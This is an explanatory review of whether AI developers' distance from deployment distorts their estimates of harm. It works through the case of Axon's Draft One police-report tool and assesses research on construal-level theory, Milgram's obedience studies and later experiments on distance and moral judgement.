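# How distance from deployment shapes AI developers' perception of risk and harm

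## What is distance from deployment, and what would count as a biased judgement?

Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems pass through several organisations before they affect anyone. One company trains a general model, others build products on it, and others buy those products and put them to use, which the industry calls deployment. A developer (anyone who designs, trains, tests or integrates an AI system) therefore seldom meets the affected people, meaning everyone whose life the system changes, whether or not they use it. Distance from deployment is how far a developer is from a system's use and its effects, in place, time, social position or number of intermediate steps. The question is whether this distance makes developers overestimate or underestimate harm.

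In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) mapped relationships among about 9,700 organisations, starting from 36 makers of large models and searching public documents from November 2022 to October 2026. They call one organisation upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work, and they call the recipient downstream. Chip makers are far upstream, followed by cloud firms, data suppliers and model providers, then the builders of applications, and finally businesses and consumers. Cen and colleagues describe a network rather than a line because a firm can hold several of these positions at once and data from users often flows back to model makers. Their map ends at the end-user, so it leaves out people who are affected by a system but don't use it.

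### One product, from base model to bystander

Draft One, a program that drafts police reports, is the product of one path through this network. The path starts with the researchers at OpenAI who trained GPT-4, a large language model (a program that learns from a very large body of text how to generate text). OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 as a general-purpose tool. A product team then has to turn such a model into a service that other firms can rent. Axon, an American maker of police body cameras, used Microsoft's version of that service for Draft One, according to Microsoft's *Axon enhances public safety and cuts report-writing time in half* (2024).

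Axon, the integrator, makes software that transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera and has the model turn the transcript into a first-person narrative, which the officer edits. Axon's staff saw much more of police work than OpenAI's researchers had any reason to. Security Management's *AI Meets Incident Reports* describes pilot projects with two police agencies, about 100 hours of ride-alongs, and weekly meetings with the department in Fort Collins, Colorado, whose officers asked for a short-report option and got it. Axon also spoke to prosecutors, public defenders and community groups. When it put Draft One on sale in April 2024, the default settings ruled out reports on felonies and arrests, and the program inserted absurd passages that the officer had to delete before signing, to check that someone had read the text.

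The deployer, here the police department, can undo such choices. By about early 2025, Fort Collins was using Draft One for all police reports, had switched off the absurd passages, and left out the optional disclaimer about the tool. The user is the officer who signs the report. The next person affected is the one described in the report, who never chose Draft One and may not know it exists. The ACLU (2024), a US civil-liberties organisation, points out that a police report is often the only official account of an incident, and it can weigh heavily in decisions about guilt and punishment.

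Little information travels back up this path. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that campaigns against AI-written police reports, found in 2025 that Draft One kept no copy of its first draft. Once the officer pastes the text into the report and closes the window, the draft is gone, so nobody can later tell whether a mistake came from the model or the officer. An Axon manager said this was because the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers. When a Colorado department asked for a list of its own Draft One reports, an Axon representative replied that "this wasn't a scenario we anticipated needing to make easy", though Axon turned out to have an internal record of them. A researcher at OpenAI is therefore unlikely to learn that a tendency of the model put a false sentence into a police report.

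### Four kinds of distance

Each step along the path adds distance, but not always the same kind. Spatial distance is physical separation, as between an office in San Francisco and a patrol car in Colorado. Temporal distance is the time between a developer's decision and its effect. Thirteen months passed between the release of GPT-4 and that of Draft One, and a trial may come much later. Social distance is difference in group, status or circumstances, as between an engineer and a suspect who may live in the same city but have little else in common. Causal distance is the number of people and systems in between. If we count only organisations and people, there is one (the officer) between the department's administrator and the person in the report, two (the department and the officer) between an Axon engineer and that person, and four between the OpenAI researcher and that person.

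Space, time and social distance come from psychology. *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010), the main statement of a theory about how abstractly people picture remote things, measures distance from the self in the here and now. The theory's fourth dimension is hypotheticality, on which less likely events are more distant, as *The Long and Winding Road to Uncertainty* explains. This is a problem for a study of risk because if "distant" already includes "unlikely", distant harms seem unlikely by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. Causal distance is a better fourth dimension here because one can count the causal steps without asking anybody how probable the harm is.

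Psychological distance is also a feeling, whereas distance from deployment is a fact about someone's job. The two often coincide. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers and found that they thought of their work as "near" to or "far" from the end user, and believed they had more control over a system's effects when it had fewer possible uses. But an engineer who works far away can have a vivid sense of a suspect after a police ride-along, and someone who works next door to a police station may never think about the people inside.

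The kinds of distance also tend to occur together. Nagel and Waldmann, in *Deconfounding distance effects in judgments of moral obligation*, note that physical nearness usually brings more direct information, shared group membership and more power to help. In five experiments that separated these factors, distance itself did not influence people's sense of obligation towards strangers in need. If engineers in California and engineers inside a police department judged a risk differently, that would therefore be very little evidence that physical distance caused the difference.

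Causal distance has some effect of its own on moral judgement. *A Causal Proximity Effect in Moral Judgment* reports three experiments, with 1,302 participants in all, that varied the length of the chain between an action and its outcome and the strength of its links. Participants judged more leniently when the chain was longer or weaker, mainly because the outcome seemed harder to foresee, but the effects were small once the researchers controlled for factors that earlier studies had not separated from causal distance. In *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events*, Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado (2024) told 90 British participants about a man who instructs another man to attack a woman, and the woman dies. On average, participants gave the attacker 58 per cent of the causal responsibility and the instigator 42 per cent. In a follow-up with 99 participants, some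 read a version in which the woman survives the attack but later dies in a fall caused by her injury. They rated both men as less responsible and her death as harder for the men to foresee. The participants in all these studies judged other people's acts after the event, which differs from a developer forecasting the effects of her own product.

It is correct to discount a risk somewhat when a long chain separates the developer from the harm. If an error has to get past four checkpoints and has an even chance at each, it reaches the affected person one time in sixteen. But an upstream model feeds many products. With 50 independent paths like this, the probability that the error gets through on at least one of them is 1 − (15/16)^50, or about 96 per cent. People are bad at estimating this second kind of probability. Davies and Roy-Stang, in a 2025 review of human biases in AI safety, describe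 an experiment in which participants could bet on drawing a red marble seven times running from a bag that was 90 per cent red (a 48 per cent chance), or on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10 per cent red (52 per cent). They consistently chose the first bet, despite its worse odds. So a researcher far upstream might judge the risk from every product correctly and still underestimate the total, even without feeling remote from the people affected.

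### Likelihood, severity and who should act

EFF worries that a suspect may say "yeah" to show that he is listening, and the draft report will record it as a confession. A developer may misjudge how likely this is, meaning how many reports in 10,000 still contain such a line after the officer edits them. She may misjudge how severe it is, if she imagines a quick correction when the real result is a night in a cell or a plea deal. She may also be wrong about whether OpenAI, Axon, the police department or the officer should act.

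A risk judgement consists of likelihood and severity, which facts can in principle settle. Deciding who ought to prevent faulty drafts takes more than counting them. Fort Collins tells its officers that they are responsible for whatever they sign. That rule is defensible, but if every party assigns responsibility to another in this way, the result is what *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes as a "nobody's fault" environment. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists nine conditions under which accountability for AI fails, including the dilution of responsibility within an organisation and along its supply chain.

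The distinction matters because "that's not my problem" is easily mistaken for "there is no problem". The engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed consistently acknowledged harms but thought dealing with them was somebody else's job, usually at another point in the supply chain. That view may be a moral failing, but it isn't an underestimate of the harm.

### Four explanations for a low estimate

Suppose an engineer greatly underestimates the rate of false confessions. One explanation is distorted judgement, meaning she has the relevant facts but gives them less weight because the people concerned are distant from her.

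She may also lack the facts. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the organisation that finally uses a system may not know its risks. Suppliers keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial confidentiality; a supplier may not realise that it has created a risk; and some risks appear only in use, because they arise from the combination of several suppliers' technologies. Secrecy and late-appearing risks hinder knowledge just as much in the other direction, from the organisation using the system back to its suppliers. One of Widder and Nafus's participants knew all his current clients but expected to lose track of them once his company's software went public and had perhaps 10,000 clients.

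Incentives and lack of authority are another explanation. An engineer who gains nothing from finding a problem, and couldn't fix it anyway, has little reason to estimate the risk carefully or to report an alarming estimate. One participant told Widder and Nafus, "I don't have time allocated during my normal week" for responsible AI. Another learned from an announcement that executives had cancelled two of his team's large contracts over ethical concerns. He agreed with the decision but would have liked to take part in it.

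Selection, meaning who takes such jobs and stays in them, can also affect how developers rate risk. If people who think a product is dangerous don't apply, or leave, those who remain will rate its risks lower than outsiders do, even though the job has changed nobody's mind. Interviews with current staff can't detect this because they leave out the people who never applied or who left.

More than one of these explanations may apply to the same engineer, but they predict different things. Complete error records should correct an estimate that was low because the engineer lacked information, but should do much less to correct one that distance has distorted. An anonymous question with a prize for accuracy should reveal an estimate that an employee was withholding. Neither method would address selection. Testing for selection requires comparing people's judgements before and after they take the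 job, or randomly assigning people to work near deployment or far from it.

### When a low estimate is a bias

Davies and Roy-Stang use a definition in which a cognitive bias reliably produces beliefs that are "systematically distorted compared to some aspect of objective reality". The errors must tend in one direction rather than scatter randomly, and there must be a true value to compare them with. For the question of distance, a systematic bias is a predictable error that remains when information is held constant. Without that last condition, plain ignorance would count as bias.

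An invented experiment shows what this demands. An experimenter gives several hundred developers the same incident file about a report-writing tool and asks how many reports in 10,000 will contain a false confession. Chance divides them into two groups. One group reads that the users are local and already at work with the tool, the other that they are abroad and will start in two years. The true rate, which the experimenter knows from records, is 2 in 10,000 in both settings. The average answers might come out in any of these ways:

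| Users local and current | Users abroad, two years off | Effect of distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | causes underestimation |
| 8 | 2 | improves accuracy |
| 4 | 1 | turns an overestimate into an underestimate |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | none; both groups are too low for some other reason |

In each of the top three rows, distance divides the answers by four. The true rate determines whether this makes them more or less accurate, so a study that reports only the gap between near and far groups can show that distance influences judgement, but not whether that influence is a bias.

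The design deals with the rival explanations fairly well, because the experimenter assigns people to groups at random rather than by career, everyone reads the same file, and nobody's salary depends on the answer. Its weakness is that "abroad, two years off" is itself information. A sensible engineer might expect a patch before then, or worse transcription in another language, and have good reason to adjust her estimate. The experimenter would have to specify the software version, language and settings, and ask for an estimate under those conditions. Severity is harder to test, because a judgement of it can't be shown to be wrong unless it is expressed in a unit, such as days in custody.

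The row in which distance helps describes a real possibility. Scope neglect is the tendency to respond similarly to problems of very different sizes. In one experiment, participants would spend about $80 to save 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000. Davies and Roy-Stang report that scope neglect is more common in decisions close to the decision-maker in time and feeling, and suggest that people may weigh differences in impact more accurately from further away. They recommend that people with no personal involvement in a project evaluate it before launch. But willingness to pay for birds is not an estimate of an error rate, so this evidence only makes a benefit from distance plausible.

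The same caution applies to much of the research, because it measures distress, willingness to harm or a sense of duty rather than risk judgement. An engineer can know the exact rate of false confessions and feel no distress, or be miserable about a harm that she correctly thinks is very rare. Someone who releases a dangerous tool may have underestimated the danger, or may have seen it clearly and found a way not to blame himself, which psychologists call moral disengagement. Nagel and Waldmann measured felt obligation, and Cheung and colleagues measured mainly responsibility, blame and punishment. Most of the evidence on distance and harm concerns outcomes like these, so it bears on developers' risk judgements only if people who feel less, or feel less obliged to act, also expect less harm.

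## Do people think more abstractly about what is far away?

Construal-level theory, which the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope began to develop in 1998, holds that people think more abstractly about remote things and that this changes what they decide. If so, distance might distort a developer's judgement even when she has the facts. A person's construal level is how abstractly or concretely she pictures something. *The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction* (Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a slice of pie, which one can picture as homemade blueberry pie with a lattice crust or simply as dessert.

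In theory, the more psychologically distant an event is, the more people think about its purpose and central features and the less they think about its circumstances. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks of well-dressed people celebrating a couple's love, but the day before, she thinks about what to wear and how to get from the hotel to the ceremony.

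The proposed reason is that abstract ideas stay useful across longer distances. A request to play a CD works only where people have CDs, whereas a request to play some music works almost anywhere. The theory therefore predicts the same shift towards abstraction whether something is distant in time, distant in space, socially distant or unlikely.

Finally, distance should affect people's judgements as well as their thoughts. Desirability is part of the abstract picture of an option and feasibility is part of the concrete one, so distance should make people care more about desirability and less about feasibility. Soderberg and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment by Todorov, Goren and Trope, who asked people how willing they were to sign up for various promotional campaigns. Participants were keener on attractive offers and less keen on convenient ones when a campaign was unlikely to take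 place. Psychologists call such effects on evaluations, predictions and behaviour the downstream consequences of distance.

The theory implies that an engineer working on Draft One two years before its launch will think more about officers saving time and less about a man at the roadside whose "yeah" ends up in the report as a confession. If she estimates risk by imagining ways the tool could fail, a less detailed picture gives her fewer failures to count, and her estimate comes out too low. That last inference goes beyond the theory, but it is the most direct explanation of how abstraction could lead her to underestimate harm. It depends on distance making people think abstractly.

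### The first experiments

Liberman and Trope's first test used the Behavior Identification Form, a questionnaire that Vallacher and Wegner published in 1989. It lists 25 everyday activities and offers two descriptions of each, one about how a person does it and one about why. For "locking a door", the choices are "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house". The score is the number of "why" descriptions a person picks, and a higher score counts as more abstract thinking.

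In 1998 Liberman and Trope gave 19 of these items to 32 people. Some imagined doing the activities tomorrow and others next year. The next-year group chose more abstract descriptions. The effect size (d) was 0.92, meaning that the two groups' averages differed by 0.92 standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the average person in the next-year group scored higher than about 82 per cent of the tomorrow group, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

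Fujita and colleagues ran a similar test of spatial distance in 2006. They asked 68 students at a New York university to imagine having moved to a new apartment, either just outside New York, under 3 miles away, or just outside Los Angeles, over 3,000 miles away. The students then chose between descriptions of 13 things they might do there. Those who imagined Los Angeles chose more abstract descriptions (d = 0.55).

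Both samples were small, so both estimates were very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the experiment on time, roughly the range of true effects compatible with the data, ran from 0.18 to 1.66. Small studies also tend to overestimate effects when journals prefer positive results. With 32 participants, only a large difference is statistically significant by the usual test, so published studies are disproportionately those with large differences, whether by luck or not.

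### What the published studies add up to

In 2015 Soderberg and colleagues combined 125 studies of distance and abstraction, with 310 effects in total. The average effect was 0.475 (in Hedges' g, a version of d corrected for small samples), which means the average person in the "far" group thought more abstractly than about 68 per cent of the "near" group. All four kinds of distance had similar effects. Laboratories connected to the theory's founders did not find larger effects than independent ones, and the effects did not shrink over the years.

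There were signs of missing studies, however. Soderberg and colleagues plotted each result against its precision. Without publication bias, small studies should scatter evenly on both sides of the average, but the plot was lopsided, as if small studies with weak results had gone unpublished. A standard correction, which fills in the apparently missing studies (39 here), lowered the average to 0.299. They still preferred the uncorrected figure, arguing that unreliable questionnaires make effects look smaller than they are, which would offset publication bias to some extent. They conceded that nobody could know which error was larger. The agreement among laboratories and years is not very reassuring either, since a bias that affected the whole field equally would not show up in those comparisons.

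Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data in a 2024 preprint, which Calderon and colleagues summarise. They used robust Bayesian meta-analysis, which averages statistical models that assume publication bias or none, and a real effect or none, giving more weight to those that explain the data better. After correction for publication bias, the estimated effect of distance on abstraction was near zero. They also found far more positive results in the literature than studies of that size should have produced.

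This doesn't prove that the true effect is zero. In *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, on his blog Replication Index, Ulrich Schimmack argues that the method can pull an estimate towards zero twice, through its starting assumptions about the size of real effects and through the weight it gives to models with no effect. Schimmack is also critical of construal-level theory. In an earlier post, *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit*, he analysed 3,970 test results from 200 articles and estimated that only about 14 per cent of the tests researchers had run would have been significant without selective reporting. He predicted that the large replication then in preparation would find an effect below 0.2.

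Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood, in *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*, point out that small changes in the assumptions behind such corrections can greatly change the answer. Ledgerwood worked on the 2015 meta-analysis, and all three now think it probably overestimated the effect. They concluded that the field needed new, larger experiments with analyses fixed in advance.

### The multilab test

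Calderon and colleagues ran by far the largest of these. It was a registered report, so reviewers judged the plan before anyone collected data. Between July 2023 and October 2024, 78 laboratories tested 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions, most of them students. Each participant was randomly assigned to one of four experiments, and then to its near or far version.

Two of the experiments repeated the studies of 1998 and 2006, using places chosen to suit each laboratory. Participants in Gothenburg, for example, imagined living just outside Gothenburg or just outside Kiruna, more than 1,200 km away. Calderon and colleagues found no suitable study to repeat for the other two kinds of distance, so they designed their own. For social distance, a 24-year-old British woman might imagine the activities of Hannah, who is 26 and shares her interests and educational background, or those of Paul,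 who is 44 and shares neither. For likelihood, participants imagined that a friend had either a 95 or a 5 per cent chance of getting a new job, and that they would help the friend move house if it happened.

| Distance | Average abstract choices, near and far | Original d | d in 2026 | d after allowing for positive wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 9.09 and 9.41 of 19 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
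| Space | 8.31 and 8.41 of 13 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Social | 10.60 and 9.28 of 25 | none | −0.27 | 0.006 |
| Likelihood | 4.53 and 4.62 of 9 | none | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Only the effect of time was in the predicted direction and distinguishable from zero, though barely (d = 0.08, interval from 0.003 to 0.16). An effect of this size puts the average person in the next-year group above about 53 per cent of the tomorrow group. People who imagined next year picked, on average, a third of one extra abstract description out of 19. Five of the 19 items clearly showed this difference, and another five clearly showed the reverse.

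The social result contradicted the theory, since people described the distant person's actions more concretely. This happened because the questionnaire's abstract answers also sounded nicer, as a reviewer had warned they might and a separate group of raters confirmed. For example, participants could describe resisting temptation concretely as "saying 'no'" or abstractly as "showing moral courage", and greeting someone as "saying hello" or "showing friendliness". They tended to choose the more positive description for the person who resembled them, and the effect of social distance disappeared once Calderon and colleagues controlled for how positive each answer sounded.

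The earlier experiments were too small to reliably detect an effect of 0.08. They typically had 70 participants, which gives about a 5 per cent chance of detecting it, while an 80 per cent chance requires almost 5,000. In the larger study, the effects varied no more between laboratories than chance would produce, so the result did not depend much on where people took part.

Calderon and colleagues' selection rules favored studies that supported the theory, since they excluded any study that an earlier replication had failed to confirm or whose original result did not fit the theory. Another team chose studies at random. SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a talk at the Budapest meeting of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science, reported repeating 20 randomly selected studies with samples 2.5 times the original size, 6,513 people in all. Nineteen of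 the 20 failed to replicate. The average effect was a correlation below 0.10, equivalent to a d of about 0.2 at most.

### The defenders' reply

Supporters of the theory responded to the multilab study in a commentary, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*. They argue that many participants were inattentive or did not take part in their native language, that some translations lost the meaning of the original, and that the scenarios were confusing, weak or confounded with how positive the answers sounded. They also reanalysed some of the data and ran a new replication, both of which showed an effect of time on abstraction.

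Some of these complaints are stronger than others. About 17 per cent of participants couldn't correctly recall the distance they had been asked to imagine or the person's name, which is a lot for such a simple question. But when Calderon and colleagues excluded these participants, the estimate for time stayed at 0.08, although its interval now just included zero. Exploratory comparisons between countries and languages showed no differences, so bad translation is unlikely to explain the whole result.

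Judging by people's ratings, the scenarios don't look weak. People rated next year as much more distant than tomorrow (d = 0.98), and the differences were even larger for the other three scenarios. The commentary reasonably objects that these ratings did not check the actual manipulations, because each participant rated a scenario from an experiment they had not taken part in. Someone can read that an event happens next year and rate it as distant without picturing their life then.

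The experiment by Sánchez and colleagues suggests that such involvement could matter. They had students at the University of California, Davis, enter the date one day or one year ahead and spend a minute imagining their life at that time. After they excluded students who got the date wrong or failed an attention check, the effect of time among the remaining 485 was 0.276, with an interval from 0.097 to 0.455. A true effect between about 0.10 and 0.16 is compatible with both this result and the multilab one. However, Sánchez and colleagues also list an unpublished 2009 study of 897 participants, in which people thought less abstractly about the more distant future.

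Reaction times also provide some evidence. In *Association between abstraction level and time* (Bausenhart, Ulrich and Kaup, 2023), people sorted words by pressing one of two keys. They responded faster when words about the future shared a key with abstract nouns and words about the present shared one with concrete nouns. The pattern was largely absent for words about the past, although under the theory, past and future distance should have the same effect. Associations between words are also only indirect evidence of how people picture events.

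A fair objection is that the questionnaire behind much of this evidence covers only the difference between how and why, whereas the theory also describes abstraction in terms of broad categories and ends as opposed to means. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, a second commentary, also raises concerns about measurement and design, and asks researchers to revise theories as evidence accumulates rather than declare them successes or failures. But scores on the questionnaire do change substantially when experimenters tell people to think abstractly (d = 1.42). Calderon and colleagues tested five measures this way on a computer, and only the questionnaire worked as intended. If distance had a large effect on thinking about how and why, the questionnaire should have detected it.

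### What is left for developers

Overall, the evidence suggests that people may think slightly more abstractly about the distant future, but there is no good evidence that physical distance, social distance or low likelihood has the same effect. An engineer in San Francisco probably doesn't picture an arrest in Colorado more abstractly just because Colorado is far away. The participants in these experiments were mostly students thinking about familiar things such as brushing teeth. An engineer who has never watched an arrest may well have only a vague idea of one, but that would be because she lacks information, not because the arrest is far away.

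Soderberg and colleagues found another reason for doubt. Distances that participants imagined had larger effects (0.55) than distances they believed were real (0.35). They suggest that imagining a scenario takes more mental effort than noticing a date or a place. A developer's distance from deployment is real, and nobody asks her to imagine it, so the smaller effect may be more relevant to her.

The multilab study tested only the first step, from distance to abstraction. It did not test whether distance changes judgements or behaviour, so earlier findings that it does could still be true. In the 2015 meta-analysis, the effects on judgements and behaviour were larger than the effect on abstraction. They averaged 0.526 over 179 studies, or 0.383 after correction for missing studies. Calderon and colleagues ask how such a small effect on thinking could account for such large effects on behaviour.

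If distance affects judgement only through abstraction, it can't produce downstream effects as large as the published 0.5 standard deviations. If distance raises abstraction by 0.08 standard deviations and abstraction predicts a person's judgement perfectly, judgement would also shift by 0.08. With a more realistic correlation of 0.3 between abstraction and judgement, it would shift by 0.024, which no feasible study of developers could detect. Allowing for unreliable measurement of abstraction would raise these figures somewhat, but not to 0.5. Either the downstream effects, two of which concern risk, are also much smaller than published, or distance changes judgement by some other means.

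### Harsher moral judgement

Eyal, Liberman and Trope reported in 2008 that people condemned wrongdoing more severely, and praised good deeds more warmly, when the acts were psychologically distant. This fits the theory, because an abstract view of an act keeps the moral principle but leaves out the extenuating circumstances. Gong and Medin repeated the research in 2012 and reached the opposite conclusion.

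To settle the matter, Žeželj and Jokić (2014) ran four studies with larger samples in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*. Two varied distance in time and found no systematic effect. One varied social distance, and its result matched Eyal and colleagues' finding. The last varied construal level directly instead of distance. In this kind of experiment, people first practise thinking about either how or why they do things, and then judge an unrelated misdeed. Gong and Medin, in *Commentary on Žeželj and Jokić (2014)*, note that such experiments consistently find that people in the concrete, "how" frame of mind condemn wrongdoing more harshly, but they found the results for distance in time puzzling.

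These results fit the theory poorly. If concrete thinking makes people harsher and distance makes them think abstractly, then distance should make them more lenient. Their greater severity towards socially distant people must therefore have another cause. A simple explanation would be that people make excuses for those who resemble them.

Even if the finding is correct, it has limited relevance to developers. The participants judged wrongdoing that was itself close or distant, whereas a developer's own decision is close to her and the people it affects are far away. Separate experiments test how readily people harm someone remote. People can also condemn an act more harshly without expecting more harm from it.

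### Riskier gambles

The other claim is that distance makes people take bigger gambles. Sagristano, Trope and Liberman (2002) reasoned that the prize determines how desirable a bet is, while the odds determine how feasible it is. They therefore expected people to attend to the odds when a bet is imminent and to the prize when it is a long way off. For example, a 90 per cent chance of winning $10 and a 10 per cent chance of winning $90 are both worth $9 on average. They found that people leaned towards bets like the first in the near future and bets like the second in the distant future.

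This tendency would be worrying in someone planning a product launch. An engineer might be drawn to what a report-writing tool could achieve in two years' time and pay too little attention to the chance that it will work properly. But the size of a harm is an outcome too. If distance makes people attend to outcomes at the expense of odds, we would expect the same engineer to worry too much about a distant but very unlikely disaster. So even if the 2002 result is sound, it does not show whether distance makes developers rate risks too low or too high, because that depends on whether they are thinking mainly about the benefits or the harms.

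The experimenters in the gambling research also told participants the odds, so participants only had to decide how much a 10 per cent chance mattered to them. A developer usually has to work out for herself whether the chance of harm is 10 per cent or 1 per cent, and we can't infer how well she does that from a preference for long shots.

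## Are people readier to harm someone they cannot see?

Distance could change what people do even if it hardly changes how abstractly they think. The most famous evidence comes from experiments that Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, ran in 1961 and 1962. He told volunteers to give another man an electric shock each time the man made a mistake in a memory test, and to raise the voltage in steps from 15 to 450 volts. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. If a volunteer hesitated, an experimenter told him to go on.

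### Milgram's four distances

Milgram ran four versions with 40 men in each, bringing the victim closer each time.

| Position of the victim | Volunteers who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Next room, silent except for pounding on the wall | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Next room, protesting audibly | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Same room, a few feet away | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Same room, with the volunteer forcing his hand onto a metal plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |

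Volunteers were almost as ready to harm the victim when they could hear him as when they could not, but they were less ready when he was in the same room. Their readiness fell further when they had to touch him, but this drop is small enough that it could be due to chance.

Several things changed at once when the victim entered the room. The volunteer could see him suffer, knew the victim was watching, and could plainly connect the switch to the cry of pain. The two men could also more easily feel like allies against the experimenter. Milgram suggested all of these explanations, but his design can't separate them. Distance from the experimenter mattered too. When the experimenter gave orders by telephone, only 9 of 40 volunteers went to 450 volts.

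Later critics questioned Milgram's data. In *Behind the Shock Machine* (2012), the psychologist Gina Perry used recordings from his archive to show that the experimenter often departed from his script and pressed some volunteers harder than the published accounts suggest. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2020) examined an unpublished analysis from the archive and found that volunteers who believed the shocks were painful tended to stop earlier. Only about 56 per cent of volunteers had told Milgram that they fully believed the shocks were painful.

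A man crying out a few feet away may have been more convincing evidence of the shocks than thumps on a wall. If so, part of the drop in obedience from 65 to 30 per cent across the four distances came from stronger belief in the shocks, not from reluctance to hurt someone nearby. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) combined 21 of Milgram's conditions, with 740 volunteers, and still found less obedience when the victim was closer, but their reanalysis can't correct faults in the original data.

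### Ladybirds and a grinding machine

Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* describes a 2017 experiment in which Abraham Rutchick, a psychologist at California State University, Northridge, studied killing at a distance without a human victim. Students believed they were testing a machine that ground up ladybirds. Each received ten of the insects in clear capsules and had to kill at least two. The machine was fake, and no ladybirds died. One group sat two feet from it, while the others operated it remotely, watching and listening by video link. The researchers told half of the remote group that the machine was nearby and the other half that it was across the country.

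Students in the same room as the machine killed fewer ladybirds than the remote students did. Whether the remote students thought the machine was nearby or thousands of miles away made no significant difference. The magazine gives 317 participants, while CSUN Today's *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017), from the university's news service, gives more than 330. The CSUN article also reports that students who killed more had fewer negative emotions by their own account. Killing may have dulled their feelings, or students who minded it less may have killed more.

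The experiment compares sitting beside the machine with watching it on a screen. The remote students could still see and hear the machine, so this doesn't test the effect of not seeing it. Sitting two feet from a grinder is also more unpleasant than watching one on a monitor, and students may have found it easier to doubt a death they watched on video.

The requirement that students kill at least two ladybirds also complicates Rutchick's results. The Psychologist, a British magazine, describes an experiment by Martens and Kosloff in which people put woodlice into a supposed exterminator during two 12-second rounds. Those who believed the killing was real inserted an average of 4.6 in the first round and 5.4 in the second, while those who knew it was a simulation inserted about 5.5 in both. If killing makes further killing easier, Rutchick's totals partly reflect how readily students continued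 after the two compulsory killings. Killing ladybirds is also a poor guide to how drone crews treat people, although Rutchick had drone warfare in mind.

### Medical advice by video

In a 2015 experiment reported in *Making Decisions From a Distance*, Lee, Fruchter and Dabbish recruited 74 people in an American city to advise a young woman about her health, either face to face or by video. She worked for the researchers, but participants thought she was another volunteer.

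She asked about two decisions. The first was between a painless treatment for an abdominal problem, with a 20 to 25 per cent chance that the problem would return, and a very painful one with almost no such chance. The second was whether to add a drug to her allergy treatment. The drug had an 85 per cent chance of giving her two more years without symptoms and a 15 per cent chance of giving her two fewer.

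Lee and her co-authors excluded people who were suspicious of the woman or failed an attention check, which left 46 participants. Video made no overall difference to either recommendation. Recommendations differed only among participants whom the researchers classed as defining themselves through their relationships. In this group, 66 per cent recommended the risky drug in person and 100 per cent by video, and 44 per cent recommended the painful treatment in person and 91 per cent by video. Among people who define themselves by their own qualities and achievements, the differences were not significant, and support for the risky drug was lower by video (47 per cent) than in person (66 per cent).

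This is weak evidence. Dividing 46 people by both medium and personality leaves fewer than 12 per group on average, so two people changing their minds would move a group's percentage by almost 20 points. The personality division is also questionable. The researchers counted participants below the midpoint of a three-question independence scale as people who define themselves through relationships, but someone can score low on independence without being especially attached to other people.

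It is also unclear whether the advice given by video was worse. On average, the risky drug would give the woman 1.4 extra years without symptoms (0.85 × 2 − 0.15 × 2), so recommending it seems sensible. Lee and colleagues treated recommending the painful treatment as a sign of dehumanisation (seeing someone as less than fully human), but their questionnaire measures of dehumanisation showed no difference. Video also did not affect how abstractly participants described the woman, and those who used it reported putting more effort into her problem.

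### Separating distance from sight

Rutchick's result for the two remote groups agrees with Nagel and Waldmann's finding that distance itself does not weaken people's sense of obligation to help. But this obligation is different from willingness to harm, since someone who feels no duty to rescue a stranger may still refuse to hurt one.

In *On having very long arms* (2016), Nagel and Waldmann varied whether a faraway person's means of helping were close to the victims. People thought the person had a stronger obligation to help when the means were close. A combined analysis of 20 further experiments traced this partly to a belief that nearby means would work better, and partly to a sense that the helper was more personally involved. The analysis included failed replications, so publication bias is less of a worry.

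A developer's software is a means of this kind. It lets an Axon engineer at her desk correct a fault in Draft One that affects a police station in Colorado. If the finding carries over, people would think her more obliged to fix the fault than her distance from the station suggests. The experiments concern judgements about a helper, so they don't show whether she would feel the same about herself.

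There is some evidence that apparent distance affects willingness to harm. Alfeo, Curci and Lanciano (2026), in *The closer you are, the more it hurts*, used interactive videos of a dilemma in which a participant can sacrifice one person to save five. In their first study, 261 people saw versions in which they could push the victim, shoot him, or pull a lever that opened a trapdoor, and they were less willing to sacrifice him when they had to get closer. Because those versions differed in the type of action as well as distance, a second study, with 46 people, used the lever in every version and changed only how far away the victim appeared. Kara-Yakoubian (2026) reports in *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas* that participants were still more willing to sacrifice a victim who appeared farther away.

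Alfeo and colleagues conclude that only large differences in apparent distance matter. But someone who appears further away in a video is also harder to see, so the second study may have measured the effect of visibility rather than distance. Its dilemmas were hypothetical, and since the sacrifice saves five lives, greater willingness to make it isn't obviously a moral failure.

What people see of each other can change while the distance between them stays the same. In *Artificial Intelligence can facilitate selfish decisions by altering the appearance of interaction*, Köbis, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2023) tested the blur filters found in video-calling software and found that participants behaved more selfishly towards people who appeared blurred.

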